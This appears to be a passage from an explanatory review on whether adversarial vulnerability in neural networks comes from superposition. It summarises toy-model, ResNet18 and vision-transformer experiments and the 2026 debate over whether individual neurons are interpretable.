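*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, a 2025 paper by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, addresses the question that Elhage's group left open. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 copies of the same kind of network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The copies differed in how often each feature was present in the inputs, from always to a tenth of the time. The network packed more features into each dimension when the features were rarer.

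Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs. But changing how often features appear also changes the inputs, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that any bias would weaken the effect they measured, since sparser inputs leave fewer active units for an attack to act through.

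They then tested the reverse direction by training networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given feature density, adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension. Adversarial training might also help in some way unrelated to superposition.

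### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making such a network more robust changes its superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of superposition in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each output of a layer as a sum of a few of them. With the same number of dictionary entries per description, the autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately for robust networks than for ordinary ones.

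Gorton and Lewis take the better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation. Adversarial training might make a network stop using faint, easily reversed patterns, as the feature account holds, leaving fewer features to describe. That would be less superposition by definition, but the robustness could come from losing fragile features rather than from reducing overlap.

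They also counted the dictionary entries that were active for clean and attacked images. The table gives averages over 100,000 images.

| Stage of ResNet18 | Clean images | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Second | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Third | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Last | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. This is consistent with PGD nudging many unrelated features, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. But any attack that pushes the network into an unusual state could also raise the count, because a dictionary learned from ordinary images may need many entries to describe an unusual output. Counting the features activated by random noise of the same size would help separate these possibilities. The single-step attack barely changed the count in the last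 stage, so only some attacks have this effect.

Gorton and Lewis believe that superposition could explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of, including the success of networks trained on mislabelled attacked images. From their experiments, they conclude only that superposition is probably one cause, and they cannot say how much it contributes in real networks.

### Predicting an attack from the geometry

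If attacks exploit interference, researchers should be able to predict a perturbation from the arrangement of a network's features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes. The correct label is the class with the largest total, so the researchers can recompute it after any perturbation, which nobody can do for photographs.

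The network is linear. It compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of a target class $t$ over the source class $s$ by

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\,\delta$$

For a fixed L2 length, this is largest when $\delta$ is proportional to $W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$. In the trained networks, the evidence for a class entered the hidden layer along nearly the same direction that the network used to read it. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. When class directions overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for classes other than the source and target, which it would leave unchanged if the directions were all at right angles.

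The perturbations PGD found were almost exactly the predicted optimum, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. An independent replication let PGD continue after the model first misclassified the input, and got 1.00 in both cases.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted optimum is the gradient of the target's lead, and PGD follows gradients. The replication found the same close match when every class had its own dimension, even though those attacks failed. An attack that doesn't use gradients is a fairer test. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reached a cosine of 0.55 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. In the replication, random perturbations that happened to succeed reached only 0.21.

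Varying the amount of superposition gives better evidence. The table shows robust accuracy as the number of classes per dimension rises, with the number of dimensions fixed.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
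| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The figures differ partly because the replication trained its networks for longer and used a stronger attack, but the trend is the same. In a separate test with one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attempts and found no adversarial examples. The network's answer changed only when another class's evidence truly became the largest, which also changed the correct label. When they kept one class direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's evidence.

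### When attacks transfer in the toy networks

A network with more classes than dimensions can often arrange the classes in several equally good ways. Two networks with different arrangements have different interference, so an attack on one may fail on the other. Stevinson and colleagues suspected that correlations in the data limit which arrangements networks learn, because a network does better if features that often occur together interfere as little as possible.

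They trained networks from different starting weights on three kinds of data, and compared 45 pairs of networks for each:

- With independent classes, the arrangements varied widely and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred.
- When classes tended to appear in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33 per cent transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from a rotation, and 98 per cent transferred.

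The rotation does not matter, since attacks on the input work equally well on a network and a rotated copy of it.

The replication also found that transfer rises as correlations make the arrangements more alike, though its rates differed from the original's. The arrangements themselves differed too. Classes that appeared together did stay nearly at right angles when there were enough dimensions, but they collapsed onto a shared direction when there were very few. Correlated data can therefore force networks into a common geometry without minimising interference between the correlated features.

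This could explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. Many networks would share the interference caused by the data, while any interference that depends on the starting weights would be specific to one network. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks might exploit the second kind, but nobody has tested that on photographs.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues next experimented with photographs, mainly using vision transformers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores to control how much the class directions overlapped, then tested whether those overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of other classes. For example, an attack that changed the classification of an image from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse.

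For each attack, they compared the predicted effect on every other class, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, with the perturbation's effect as estimated from the gradients of the class scores. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

| Dimensions before the class scores | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
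|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also rose with overlap on three other image datasets and in two other architectures. Part of this rise is inevitable, because every class score depends on the image only through the narrow layer. An attack that favours car over truck has little freedom in how it affects the other classes if that layer has two dimensions, and much more if it has ten.

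The last column is a bigger problem for superposition as an explanation of real attacks. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap by four fifths, but robust accuracy hardly changed. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterwards fell from about 20 to 15 per cent. In the artificial task, by contrast, giving each class its own dimension had removed nearly all the vulnerability.

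Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that compression does not cause fragility simply by reducing the network's capacity. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images fell along with clean accuracy, while robust accuracy was low at every width. But the figures also show that overlap between class directions cannot be the main cause of fragility in these classifiers. Interference between features in earlier layers might be, but measuring it would require finding those features first.

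Superposition-like effects can also appear without a narrow layer. The group trained vision transformers with increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The last representation had 384 dimensions, but as weight decay increased, the number needed to capture 95 per cent of its variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between an attack's predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that ordinary training choices can change which classes an attack disturbs, but not that they make attacks more successful.

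Transfer on photographs is harder to explain this way. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights developed similar overlaps, such as cat lying close to dog. But when the group started from a vision transformer already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was near 100 per cent and this structure disappeared. The classes were evenly spaced, as in neural collapse, and their order varied randomly between networks. If class geometry controlled transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between such networks. The group measured transfer rates on the artificial task, so this prediction remains untested.

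The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The group also attacked a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network represented numbers as waves of several frequencies, without superposition, but perturbations that disturbed several frequencies at once still fooled it. Softmax regression is also vulnerable even though it has no hidden layer, which again suggests that superposition is not necessary.

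### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers took superposition seriously partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. In late 2026, several groups challenged the idea that neurons mix unrelated features to this extent.

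In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, showed a car detector in InceptionV1 apparently spreading its signal over neurons that detect dogs. Researchers thought the network was storing the car signal there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

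Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to faults in its architecture, made worse by weak tools for studying it. In a model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts, which the superposition account would predict.

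Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". He stresses that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

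Two more detailed studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined another Qwen model and found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, though some have several unrelated roles. Cammarata co-wrote the study, as did Owen Lewis, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on superposition and attacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. One neuron seemed to respond to two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the Gospels, but it was adding the name "John" in both cases.

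These results agree with Arora and colleagues, who found earlier that describing a language model's computations takes no more neurons than it takes directions learned by sparse autoencoders.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token, which is roughly a word or part of one. It kept only the most active neurons and allowed the model's loss to rise by 2.9 per cent. Across 23 open models, larger models in a family needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

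This makes a complete account of a large model's computation harder to write down, but it doesn't show that any neuron represents several concepts. A larger model could use more neurons because it distinguishes more concepts. inneratom-ai plan a separate study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate.

### Readable neurons and overlapping directions

Even if most neurons serve one function, their effects can overlap. In a transformer, the neurons in each layer add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that every later layer reads. Each neuron pushes the stream in a fixed direction. The vision transformer that Stevinson and colleagues used has 1,536 neurons in each layer and a stream of 384 numbers, so at most 384 of those directions can be at right angles to each other.

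If all 1,536 neurons had distinct functions, the residual stream would therefore have to carry them in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar view of language models with a different argument. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. A language model's output involves the same kind of compression. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 numbers.

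The studies of neurons also concentrate on strong activations, while an attack through interference can work by adding up weak ones. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in part of their model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent, which shows that weak activations matter little on ordinary text. But an attacker would look for the rare inputs on which the effects of these weak activations all go in the same direction.

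One could test this by removing the weak activations and attacking the network again. If interference among them causes the vulnerability, the network should become harder to fool. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network learned a similar threshold for pixels, though building one in by hand was not enough to make a network robust. The test would also need attacks that don't rely on gradients, to rule out gradient masking.

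Cammarata's work on image classifiers is a more direct challenge, because in it he disputes superposition itself and not just the mixing of concepts in neurons. InceptionV1 labelled Goodfellow's panda a gibbon, and if its features do not share dimensions, that error needs another explanation. If superposition did cause the error, the retrained versions with readable neurons should be much harder to fool at the same perturbation budget. No published test appears to compare them with the original network under PGD.
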